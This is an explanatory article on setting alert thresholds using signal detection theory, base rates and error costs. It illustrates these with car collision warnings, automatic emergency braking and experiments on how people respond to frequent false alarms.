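# Setting Alert Thresholds with Signal Detection Theory and Base Rates

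## How thresholds, hit rates and rare hazards fit together

An alerting system monitors for a hazard and issues a warning when the evidence of it reaches a set threshold. Smoke detectors do this, as do systems that monitor the road ahead of a car, a patient's heart rhythm or the traffic on a computer network. The evidence is rarely conclusive, so someone has to choose the threshold, and any choice leads to some mixture of missed hazards and false alarms. Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical treatment of that choice. The choice is hard when the hazard is rare, because a detector can be very good by most ordinary measures and still be wrong almost every time it sounds.

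Signal detection theory grew out of radar. A receiver picks up an aircraft's echo together with random electrical noise, some of it from its own circuits, and the engineers who developed radar between 1938 and 1945 had to tell the two apart (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010, *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*). In the 1950s, the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed a general mathematical treatment of the problem. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote papers there on ideal detectors, and Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green applied the ideas to the psychology of perception (Acoustics Today, 2021). The theory later became the basis for designing alerts, and Hansman presents it this way to engineering students at MIT in *Information & Signal Detection Theory*.

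### Two curves and a line

Suppose a detector reduces everything it senses to a single number, the evidence, which tends to be higher when the hazard is present. Readings from many harmless occasions form a bell curve, and readings from many hazardous occasions form another, centered on a higher value. Detection is difficult because the curves overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye. In its drawing, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either.

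The threshold is a vertical line drawn somewhere on the evidence scale. Only readings to the right of it trigger an alert. A hazard to the right of the line is a hit, and a hazard to the left is a miss. A harmless occasion to the right is a false alarm, and one to the left is a correct rejection.

The hit rate is the share of hazardous occasions that trigger an alert, which is the area under the hazardous curve to the right of the line. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless occasions that trigger one, the matching area under the harmless curve. (People also use "false-alarm rate" for the share of alerts that turn out false. That is a different number, and for a rare hazard the two can be as far apart as 9% and 99%.)

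Sliding the line to the left catches more hazards but sets off more false alarms. In Swets and colleagues' illustrative figures for mammography, doctors who act whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of the women without cancer. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises those figures to 95% and 50%.

Improving both rates at once takes a better detector, one whose curves lie further apart. The measure of this is discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "dee prime": the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. (The simplest version of the theory gives both curves the same standard deviation, and so do the calculations below.) Nobody needs to see the curves to work it out. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* gives the formula:

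d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. The mammography figures give a d′ of 1.68 for the stricter setting and 1.64 for the looser one, so the two settings are practically the same detector with different thresholds.

Wichchukit and O'Mahony, who study the tasting of near-identical foods, illustrate the d′ scale with a judge who is given one item of each kind and asked which is which. The judge is right 76% of the time when d′ is 1, 92% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 3.

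The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", another term from radar) plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It starts in the lower left corner, where the threshold is so strict that nothing triggers an alert, and climbs to the upper right, where everything does. A detector that carries no information gives a straight diagonal, and a larger d′ bows the curve towards the top left. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve. The area under the curve is a common one-number summary of the detector, running from 0.5 for a useless one to 1 for a perfect one. It equals the share of those side-by-side comparisons that the detector gets right, so a d′ of 3 means an area of about 0.98.

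Inspectors apply a threshold even when nobody has chosen one for them. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them for cracks using ultrasound and 133 did so using eddy currents. Each technician's results gave one point on an ROC graph. Swets and colleagues report that the points covered almost the entire usable area of the graph, with false-alarm rates from zero to nearly 100%. Some of that scatter reflected differences in skill, since average accuracy varied widely from base to base. But the technicians plainly had no shared standard for how much evidence they needed before reporting a crack.

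### What an alert is worth when the hazard is rare

For example, a detector might have a d′ of 3 and look for a hazard that is present on 1 occasion in 1,000. That proportion is the base rate, the probability of the hazard before anyone looks at the evidence.

If the harmless peak is at 0 on the evidence scale and the hazardous peak is at 3, a threshold of about 1.36 catches 95% of hazards, because it is 1.645 standard deviations below the hazardous peak. About 8.8% of the harmless curve lies above that threshold. In 100,000 occasions with 100 hazards, 95 of the hazards trigger an alert, but so do about 8,760 of the 99,900 harmless occasions, so only about 1% of the alerts are true.

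That share is the positive predictive value, or PPV. (Machine-learning researchers call it precision.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives it directly. Write p for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate. True alerts make up p × H of all occasions and false alerts make up (1 − p) × F, so:

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

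The same rule in odds is easier to think with:

odds that an alert is true = p/(1 − p) × H/F

In the example, the odds of a hazard before the alert are 1 to 999. The alert multiplies them by 0.95/0.088, or about 11, which brings them to roughly 1 to 92. The alert is informative, but the odds remain low because they started very low.

Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the alerts true but misses more hazards. For half the alerts to be true, H/F has to equal 999, which requires a threshold of 3.39, beyond the peak of the hazardous curve. The hit rate there is about 35%, so nearly two-thirds of the hazards trigger no alert. Keeping a 95% hit rate while half the alerts are true requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.095%, and hence a d′ of about 4.75. To raise d′ from 3 to that level with the same signal, an engineer would have to cut the random scatter of the readings by more than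 a third.

Real cases can be much worse. Swets and colleagues cite a plastic-explosives detector that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered for luggage. It had a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and was estimated to produce 5 million false alerts for each true one in standard operation. By Bayes' rule, that ratio implies about one bomb in 95 million bags. A second test helps, but most positives can still be false. Swets and colleagues report that for a company's employees, with an HIV base rate of about 0.3%, a positive result on both the screening test and the more expensive confirmatory test left the probability of infection at 13%.

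Overall accuracy, the share of all occasions judged correctly, hides the problem. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, gives the example of a disease that 5% of patients have. A doctor who calls everyone healthy without examining them is right 95% of the time. In the example here, a disconnected detector that never sounds is 99.9% accurate, while a working one set to catch 95% of hazards is only 91% accurate.

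The ROC curve doesn't show the effect of the base rate either. The hit rate is calculated only from hazardous occasions and the false-alarm rate only from harmless ones. If the number of hazards doubles, the hits and misses both double, so the hit rate stays the same. The curve and its area are therefore the same at any base rate, as Metz explains. This makes the curve useful for comparing detectors but misleading as a guide to how many alerts will be true in service. For example, the d′ = 3 detector has an area under the curve of 0.98 at any base rate. With the threshold set for 95% hits, 92% of its alerts are true in a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless occasions, but only 1% are true in service at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

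Another weakness of the area under the ROC curve is that it covers the whole range of false-alarm rates, most of which may be useless for a rare hazard. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a false-alarm rate of 1% limits the PPV to about 9% even if the detector never misses. Often only a thin strip at the far left of the graph matters. If two ROC curves cross, which Metz thinks is uncommon but conceivable, the detector with the larger area may be the worse one inside that strip.

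Metz also adds a condition to the claim that the base rate makes no difference to the curve. If early disease is harder to see than advanced disease, the curve depends on the mix of early and advanced cases among the patients. Likewise, a trial with many obvious hazards will make a detector look better than it is, whatever the base rate.

### Pricing the two errors

Is a detector with a PPV of 1% badly set, then? That depends on what the errors cost.

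Let P be the probability that the hazard is present, given the evidence on one occasion. Count the cost of each error as the extra cost over responding correctly. An alert then costs (1 − P) × C(false alarm) on average, and silence costs P × C(miss). Alerting is the cheaper course when:

P > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, the system should alert whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1 in 1,001.

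P depends on the base rate as well as on the reading, so for building a detector it is handier to restate the rule in terms of the reading alone. The likelihood ratio of a reading is the height of the hazardous curve at that point divided by the height of the harmless curve. Multiplying the base-rate odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds of a hazard after the reading. The same rule then becomes: alert when

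likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × C(false alarm)/C(miss)

Swets and colleagues give an equivalent formula, with the benefits of correct decisions written out separately, and credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*. They add that the likelihood ratio at the threshold is the slope of the ROC curve at the corresponding point, so the formula identifies a point on the curve. The base rate varies so much between the groups that undergo HIV testing that, at constant costs, the best slope ranges from 3,000, in the bottom left corner of the graph, to nearly 1, near its centre.

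In the running example, (1 − p)/p is 999. If a miss is treated as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold likelihood ratio is 0.999, so the hazard's rarity and severity almost exactly cancel. The best threshold is therefore 1.5, midway between the peaks of the two curves, where their heights are equal. The hit rate there is 93% and the false-alarm rate is 6.7%. At this base rate, that means about 72 false alerts for each true one. No other threshold does better with this weighting of misses and false alarms, so a threshold can be well set even when most of its alerts are false.

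The table compares this setting with others for the same detector. Total costs cover 100,000 occasions and are in units of one false alarm, with each miss counted as 1,000 false alarms.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PPV | Total cost | Price of a miss that would make this setting the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 95% | 8.8% | 1.1% | 13,800 | 1,540 false alarms |
| 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 13,400 | 1,000 false alarms |
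| 2.33 | 75% | 1% | 7% | 26,000 | 84 false alarms |
| 3.39 | 35% | 0.035% | 50% | 65,200 | 3.4 false alarms |

Without a detector, the total would be 100,000. The last column matters when somebody demands that most alerts be true. For this detector and this hazard, a threshold that makes half the alerts true is right only if a miss is about three and a half times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is reasonable for some hazards, but missing a mid-air collision is far worse than that compared with a false alarm.

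The rule applies to the weakest evidence that still triggers an alert, where the probability of a hazard is 1 in 1,001. The PPV is higher, at 1.4%, because it is an average over all alerts, including those from readings far beyond the threshold. Comparing the PPV with the cost ratio is therefore a mistake.

The calculation is only as good as the values assigned to each outcome, and people are reluctant to state them. Swets and colleagues remark that no court has ever said how many harmless patients a hospital should detain as dangerous to avoid discharging one who turns violent. They reply that any threshold implies some balance of harms and benefits, whether or not anyone states it. This seems right to me arithmetically, and the last column of the table is an example, but it doesn't make it any easier to agree on how much weight to give a death.

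The rule treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, but a run of false alarms can make people slower to respond to the next alert (the cry-wolf effect). It also assumes that a timely alert prevents the harm from the hazard. Hansman therefore reserves the plain ROC curve for hazards inside the machine, such as an engine fire. For traffic or terrain, Hansman uses the SOC curve, which also accounts for the effect of the avoiding action.

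### Fixing a tolerable false-alarm rate instead

An older approach needs neither a base rate nor a judgment of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among all tests with a false-alarm rate within a chosen limit, the one with the highest hit rate applies a threshold to the likelihood ratio. The designer picks the limit, sets the threshold to meet it, and accepts whatever hit rate results.

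Radar engineers still work this way. For instance, *Airborne Radar Anti-Jamming Waveform Design Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* computes the probability of detecting a target from the false-alarm probability and the strength of the signal relative to jamming and noise. For the detector in the example, limiting the false-alarm probability to 1% puts the threshold at 2.33 and gives a hit rate of 75%.

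Both approaches put a threshold on the likelihood ratio, but only the cost-based threshold depends on how common the hazard is. If the hazard becomes a hundred times rarer, that threshold rises by about 1.5 standard deviations, because an alert at the old threshold would now be much less likely to be true. Under a fixed false-alarm rate, the threshold stays the same. The crew or the nurse gets roughly as many alerts as before, and the PPV falls from 7% to less than 0.1%.

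A fixed false-alarm rate makes sense when nobody knows the base rate, or when the constraint is how many alerts the staff can look into. Swets and colleagues allow for it where a designer can say that one rate is acceptable and anything above it is intolerable. A fixed rate still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the example, a 1% limit treats one miss as being as bad as 84 false alarms.

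Specifying only a hit rate does not work, because any detector can reach a high one if its threshold is low enough. Yet Swets and colleagues found that, around 2000, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and the manufacturers complied.

### A rate per what?

So far each "occasion" has been a distinct unit, such as a patient or a suitcase, but many alerting systems run continuously and have no such natural unit. Peterson and colleagues describe an observer who receives a varying voltage "during a prescribed observation interval" and then decides whether it contained a signal. Without that interval, a false-alarm rate has no definite meaning. A rate of 1% means one false alert in a hundred flights if the system makes one judgment per flight, but 36 an hour if it makes one every second.

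The choice of unit can also make a system look better than it is. If a system gives 10 false alerts in 100 harmless two-hour flights, its false-alarm rate is 10% per flight, 0.05 per flight hour, or about 0.0014% per second, but the pilots hear the same 10 alerts. The base rate also depends on the unit. A hazard that occurs on one flight in a thousand and lasts half a minute is present in a far smaller share of all the seconds flown. Using a per-second false-alarm rate with a per-flight base rate in Bayes' rule therefore gives a meaningless result.

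Converting a false-alarm rate from one unit to another takes more than multiplication, because readings a second apart resemble each other. A loose sensor on a patient's finger may keep the evidence above the threshold for a full minute, and the designer has to decide whether that counts as one false alarm or sixty before anyone can compare the rate with another system's. Hospital wards commonly count false alarms per patient-day, partly because that reflects the burden on nurses.

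## Car collision warnings: why a sensitive detector is mostly wrong

A forward collision warning monitors the road ahead, usually with radar or a camera, and alerts the driver when the car seems about to hit something. It is mainly aimed at rear-end crashes. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* (Jones, 2007) reports more than 1.8 million of these in the United States in 2005, nearly 30% of all reported crashes. But a crash is very rare for any one driver, so even a sensitive detector can produce mostly false alarms.

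Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) worked through that arithmetic in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, before the systems were common in ordinary cars. By then, radars were cheap and reliable, and engineers had accurate detection algorithms for some kinds of crash. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that most alarms from even a sensitive system would be false, because collisions are so rare.

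Suppose a system alerts in 99.9% of dangerous situations and in only 5.94% of harmless ones. Its d′ is 4.65, much better than the 3 in the earlier example. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, a million situations produce 999 true alerts and about 59,300 false ones, so only one alert in 60 is true. For half the alerts to be true, the base rate would have to be 5.6%, or one dangerous situation in 18.

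The result is poor partly because the threshold is low enough to catch almost everything. The table shows the PPV of the same detector at three thresholds and four base rates.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PPV at 1 in 10 | PPV at 1 in 100 | PPV at 1 in 1,000 | PPV at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 5.94% | 65% | 14% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 99% | 1% | 92% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 94% | 0.094% | 99% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

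At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the first setting is best only if a miss is as bad as about 35,000 false alarms. The second is best if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and the third if it is as bad as 26. A designer who sets the threshold without considering the base rate can easily choose the first setting by accident. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 review of how people use automation, say that this often happens and that false alarms commonly lead operators to neglect the system. But a crash can kill and a needless beep is a small nuisance, so the first setting is not obviously wrong for a car.

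### What drivers hear on the road

These base rates are hard to check because a continuous drive has no natural unit, but distance is easier to measure. In a trial by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning switched on. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, report one warning and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. If the warnings include the false alarms, about 220 of roughly 490 warnings were false.

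The PPV of 55% is far higher than one in 60, but it relies on a looser meaning of "true" that includes warnings about a real car ahead that the driver didn't need. Americans drove about 3 trillion miles in 2005, so the 1.8 million rear-end collisions come to about one per 1.7 million miles. At one warning per 100 miles, a driver would hear roughly 17,000 warnings for each reported collision. The trial was much too short to test this, since 49,000 miles of average driving would produce only about 0.03 collisions.

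A warning can also help when no collision is reported. If there were 100 narrow escapes for every collision, and the driver needed the warning in all of them, about one warning in 170 would be needed. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but the result suggests that the 1997 prediction was, if anything, mild.

False alarms also depend on the algorithm. An earlier NHTSA simulation tested four algorithms in four common pre-crash situations, and Lees and Lee report false-alarm figures from 14.5% to 74.6%, depending on the combination.

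The warnings still seem to prevent crashes. In 2017 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without the equipment. Cars with a forward collision warning alone struck the vehicle ahead 27% less often. Some of the difference may arise because people who pay extra for safety equipment drive more carefully anyway.

### Earlier warnings rest on weaker predictions

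For a collision warning, lowering the threshold mostly means alerting earlier. The driver needs time to react and then distance in which to brake. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle, the algorithm in Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002), in *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*, gives the warning when the remaining distance falls to:

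warning distance = v²/2a + vt + margin

Here v is the car's speed, a is the assumed braking deceleration, and t is the driver's assumed reaction time. Lee and colleagues used a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a margin of 2 metres. They compared a value for a of 0.40 g, which is firm braking, with 0.75 g, which is close to an emergency stop (g is the acceleration of gravity). At 55 mph, the warning comes about 116 metres from the obstacle with the first value and about 80 metres with the second. The lower value therefore gives the driver an extra second and a half.

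Lee and colleagues tested both settings, and no warning at all, on 120 drivers in a motion-base simulator. Each driver met two emergencies, one at 35 mph and one at 55 mph. A voice asked the driver to press a button near the mirror and count how often the digit 4 appeared on a display. Pressing the button made the car in front brake hard, and other traffic made it difficult to steer around that car. The drivers crashed in 45.5% of the emergencies without a warning, 22.5% with the late warning and 8.8% with the early one.

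The early warning helped because drivers released the accelerator sooner. They lifted their foot 1.35 seconds after the car ahead began to brake, compared with 2.21 seconds without a warning. At 55 mph, a car travels 21 metres in those 0.86 seconds. The warnings did not make drivers move their foot from the accelerator to the brake faster or brake harder.

This is strong evidence that early warnings help, but it doesn't show how often they would be false alarms. The car ahead came to a stop in every emergency, so all of these warnings were true. In one test condition, the early warning sounded only 0.07 seconds after the car ahead began to brake, when the gap was closing at less than one foot per second. In ordinary traffic, the car ahead often brakes and then speeds up again or turns off. The algorithm assumes that the car will keep braking at the same rate until it stops, and earlier warnings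 depend more on that assumption.

Jones gives two reasons why earlier alerts are more often unnecessary, meaning that they neither prevent harm nor cause it. First, sensors are less accurate at long range, so they may place a roadside object in the driver's lane. Second, the situation can change before the car reaches the detected object. On a bend, for instance, the car may point straight at a roadside object for a fraction of a second. A simple algorithm that projects the car's path straight ahead then predicts a crash, although the driver is already turning. Better sensors would reduce only the first problem, because even a perfect measurement of another car's position does not show what its driver will do next.

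### Two thresholds, or one that moves

Jones's remedy is to give a mild alert early, while the prediction is still uncertain, and a more serious one only if the danger grows. A needless mild alert does less harm than a needless serious one, so a lower probability of a hazard is enough to justify it. The early alert also gives the driver time to look for the danger before having to act.

In Jones's simulator experiment, some drivers had both alerts and others had only the late one. One version of the early alert also showed where the hazard was, so that drivers could find it faster and see what had triggered the alert. Drivers who had both alerts, including this directional early one, avoided hazards more effectively than those who had only the late alert, and they tended to respond earlier and more consistently. They also reported high trust in the system. But the early alert doesn't remove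 false alarms, and drivers may respond to it differently after years of use than after an afternoon.

The threshold can also change according to what the driver is doing. A research plan from the Volpe Center, part of the US Department of Transportation, proposed delaying or softening the warning when the driver was already paying attention to the car ahead. If the driver was about to overtake and the next lane was clear, the system might leave out the sound.

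If the system alerts more readily when the driver is inattentive, it is most sensitive when the base rate of crashes is higher. Lee and colleagues report that inattention contributes to more than 60% of rear-end crashes. Suppose that it contributes to exactly 60%, and that drivers are inattentive for 10% of the distance they drive. Their rear-end crash rate per mile would then be 13.5 times as high when they are inattentive as when they are attentive, so the same radar reading would be much more likely to justify an alert when they are inattentive. The 10% figure is only an assumption, and the method also needs a reliable way of telling whether the driver is paying attention. If the system mistakes a distracted driver for an attentive one, it will delay a warning that the driver needs.

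### False alarms that make sense to the driver

Signal detection theory puts every alert on a harmless occasion into one category. Lees and Lee suspected that drivers would not. A random beep on an empty road tells the driver nothing. If the beep comes as a car edges out of a parking space, the driver can see the reason for it, even if the car then stays put. The second kind is a nuisance alert: the system issued it as designed, but the driver judges it unneeded. (Lees and Lee call it an "unnecessary alarm".)

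They tested the difference on 64 drivers aged 20 to 35, in four groups of 16. Each driver spent about 27 minutes in a simulator at 35 mph and faced 17 staged events. Twelve were harmless, such as a wide vehicle that strayed into the lane and moved back. The other five led to a crash unless the driver braked or steered.

- One group had no warning system.
- A second group received alerts only for the five dangerous events.
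- A third group received those alerts and also a nuisance alert at each of the twelve harmless events.
- The fourth group received the five true alerts and twelve false alarms, which came 100 metres before or after the harmless events and so seemed random.

Both imperfect systems therefore had a PPV of 5 in 17, or 29%, but drivers braked for 82% of the nuisance alerts and 35% of the false alarms. Part of that gap is due to the events that triggered the nuisance alerts, since a vehicle straying into the lane is a reason to slow down even without an alert. But the drivers who got nuisance alerts also braked more often at these events than the other groups, who got no alert for them.

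The difference persisted when the danger was real. In four of the five dangerous events, the drivers who had experienced nuisance alerts braked more often than any other group. Those who had experienced false alarms slowed down less than drivers with the accurate system, and more of them had to swerve. The groups did not differ significantly in the fifth event, in which a parked car suddenly pulled out. On a five-point trust scale, the system with nuisance alerts scored 3.8, the accurate one 3.3 and the one with false alarms 2.5.

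Even the system with false alarms had some value. Half of each group also had to search for phrases on a touch-screen while driving. These distracted drivers released the accelerator more quickly with any of the three systems than with none.

Lees and Lee conclude that designers should work harder on eliminating false alarms than nuisance alerts. The experiment supports that priority, but it doesn't show that nuisance alerts are harmless. Drivers with imperfect systems heard about one alert per mile, a hundred times the rate in the NHTSA trial, but for less than half an hour. Lees and Lee expect that nuisance alerts may become annoying with longer use. The groups were also small, and collisions were too rare to compare. The results do show that false alarms can do different amounts of harm in two systems with identical hit rates and PPVs.

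### When the car brakes by itself

Automatic emergency braking doesn't have to wait for the driver to react, so the system can decide later, when its prediction is more certain. In the earlier example of a stationary vehicle at 55 mph, the warning had to come at 80 metres even if the driver braked at 0.75 g. A car that brakes equally hard by itself can wait until about 43 metres. By then, many of the situations that look dangerous at 80 metres will have passed.

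But a false alarm now means an unwanted stop, perhaps on a motorway with another car close behind. Suppose that a miss is as bad as 1,000 needless beeps and an unwanted stop is as bad as 100. A beep is then worthwhile when the probability of a crash exceeds about 0.1%, but braking is worthwhile only above 9%. That is a good reason for a car to warn first and brake later. In the Insurance Institute's 2017 comparison, cars with both functions struck the vehicle ahead about 50% less often, while cars with only the warning did so 27% less often.

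Unwanted stops do happen. In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a software error could cause false collision warnings or unexpected emergency braking. In early 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 complaints of braking with nothing in the way. That is about one complaint per 6,000 cars, but it is a poor measure of how often the cars braked for no reason, because most drivers never report a brief unwanted stop to a regulator.

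NHTSA's 2024 rule requiring automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches. The plate reflects radar strongly. In the other, the car passes between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of braking to whatever the driver applies.

These tests cover two known causes of unwanted braking, but they can't show how often it will happen in ordinary use. To show with 95% confidence that unwanted braking occurs less than once per 100,000 miles, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 miles of driving without any.

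## Experiments on how people respond to warnings that are usually false

Most alerting systems, unlike a car that brakes by itself, prevent harm only if a person acts on the alert. Frequent false alarms can make that person act late or not at all. This is the cry-wolf effect, known in one form to hospital staff as alarm fatigue. Lowering the threshold to catch more hazards can therefore result in fewer being averted.

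### The operator as a second detector

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to model a machine that raises alerts and an operator who can then check the underlying data and decide whether to act. In this model, the operator is a second detector with their own d′ and threshold. Designers usually choose the alert threshold that gives the best results for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best for the machine and operator together, and that allowing for the operator's workload can bring large gains.

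The detector in the first section has a d′ of 3, a hazard occurs on 1 occasion in 1,000, and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Used alone, the detector has a best threshold of 1.5. If each alert instead went to an operator who inspected the raw data with a d′ of 2 and acted only when a hazard then seemed more likely than not, the evidence the operator needed would depend on the PPV. At a threshold of 1.5, the odds of a hazard after an alert are 1 to 72, so the raw data would have to favour a hazard by more than 72 to 1 before the operator acted. Only 13% of real hazards produce evidence that strong. If half the alerts were true, any evidence in favour of a hazard would be enough.

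The table shows the results for 100,000 occasions with 100 hazards.

| Machine's threshold | Alerts | PPV | Hazards that trigger an alert | Hazards the operator acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 6,770 | 1.4% | 93 | 12 |
| 2.33 | 1,060 | 7% | 75 | 29 |
| 2.90 | 240 | 22% | 54 | 35 |
| 3.39 | 70 | 50% | 35 | 29 |

A threshold of about 2.9 is best for this pair, although the machine then misses nearly half the hazards.

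This operator demands much stronger evidence than the designer would. An operator who weighed errors as the designer does would act on far weaker evidence, and the best machine threshold would then be about 1.3. That is slightly lower than for the machine alone, because the operator rejects some of the false alerts. The designer may therefore need to raise or lower the threshold, depending on how operators actually behave. The example also assumes that the two detectors err independently. Sorkin and Woods assumed partly correlated errors, as when both detectors depend on the same noisy sensor, which makes the operator's check less useful.

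### Slower answers, and fewer of them

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, varied the PPV of warnings that interrupted a tracking task. Participants earned bonuses and paid penalties based on how accurately they tracked and how quickly they answered the warnings. They answered quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate PPVs, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report that in that experiment most answers were quick at PPVs of 39% and above, and most were slow at 25%, the lowest value tested.

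Getty and colleagues found these responses close to optimal for the payoffs offered. Someone with other work to do loses by dropping it for an alarm that is false three times out of four. A slow response can therefore be sensible for the operator but a serious problem for the designer, if they disagree about how harmful a late response is.

People also leave alarms unanswered, and this is harder to defend. An operator who knows only that the alarm has sounded can apply the cost rule from the first section, using the PPV as the probability of a hazard, as Botzer, Meyer and colleagues show in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*. Since every alarm from the system has the same PPV, such an operator should answer all of them or none.

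Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, a habit called probability matching. About 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

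Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% are true, answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, but answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time. Matching does much worse when hazards are rare. An operator who matched a PPV of 1.4% would respond to about one of the 93 hazards that triggered an alert in the example. But that extrapolates far below a PPV of 25%, and not everyone matches. Manzey and colleagues cite a later review by Bliss in which up to 52% of participants answered all or none of the alarms when they had no way to check them.

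People can also trust a warning too much. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had students sort items in a simulated production plant with the help of a warning light. For some students, the light carried no useful information. These students learned to discount it somewhat but kept responding to it throughout the experiment, especially when it was part of the display they were judging.

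### False alarms also spoil the silences

Meyer's results suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts: compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which is not acting when none sounds. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. If the hazard is rare, silence is nearly always correct. At a threshold of 1.5, the detector in the example is right more than 99.99% of the time when it gives no alert. Operators could then ignore the hazard until an alert sounded, however many of the alerts were false.

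Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how 32 students in four groups responded to automated warnings. The students kept a drifting target under control with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. One group had no aid, and the other three heard a synthetic voice when an automated aid classified the gauge as out of range. The students with an aid knew in advance which kind of error to expect from it.

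| Aid | Students' d′ on the gauge task | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| 32 misses, no false alarms | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| 32 false alarms, no misses | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

Both imperfect aids were right in 48 of 80 trials, but the one that gave false alarms did more harm. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to its true alerts, compared with 0.37 seconds for the aid that only missed failures. They eventually agreed with 93% of the false-alarm aid's true alerts, so they were probably checking the gauge first. They also relied less on this aid when there was no alert. It never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until it alerted them. But they seem to have kept looking at the gauge, because their tracking before any alert was worse than with the perfect aid.

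These groups are small, and the aid with false alarms also interrupted its users far more often, with 72 alerts compared to 8. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the interruptions may explain part of the damage. Another explanation they give is that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tried to make false alarms and misses equally visible. Their 60 students searched blurred images for a digit, with a red or green cue before each image and feedback after each answer. Raising the share of green cues that were correct from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect on compliance with the red ones. But when only 75% of the red cues were correct, the students did not rely on the green ones, even though 90% of those were correct. Visibility alone therefore can't explain the asymmetry.

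The students also did worse with the cues than they would have by always following them. The better cues had a d′ of 3.03, but students who could see both the cue and the image reached only 2.05 in one block and 2.39 in another.

The stakes also affect how people respond to false alarms. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer let 72 students give up a few points to look at an image again. Some were told that they were screening for cancer, and others that they were sorting two kinds of tissue. With a system prone to false alarms, the first group rechecked often, whether or not the system had raised an alarm, while the second rechecked much less. False alarms may reduce reliance most when people fear missing something.

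### Where more false alarms did little harm

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, viewed low thresholds more favourably. Student pilots did a tracking task, which stood in for flying, while a display showed other aircraft and an alert flagged those likely to pass within three miles. In the first experiment, 12 pilots used an alert with 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft. In the second, another 12 used an alert with 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

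The second group detected conflicts much more accurately, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89, and their tracking error was 11% smaller, but their responses were up to a second slower in some conditions. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that the lower threshold was justified, although they can't fully explain such a large gain in accuracy. The alert itself was only slightly better in the second experiment, with a d′ of 1.54 against 1.33.

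Even with four false alarms per miss, the PPV fell only from 78% to about 70%, because about half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course. In the rare-hazard example, a threshold of 1.5 gives about 1,000 false alarms per miss. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems with a PPV well below 50%.

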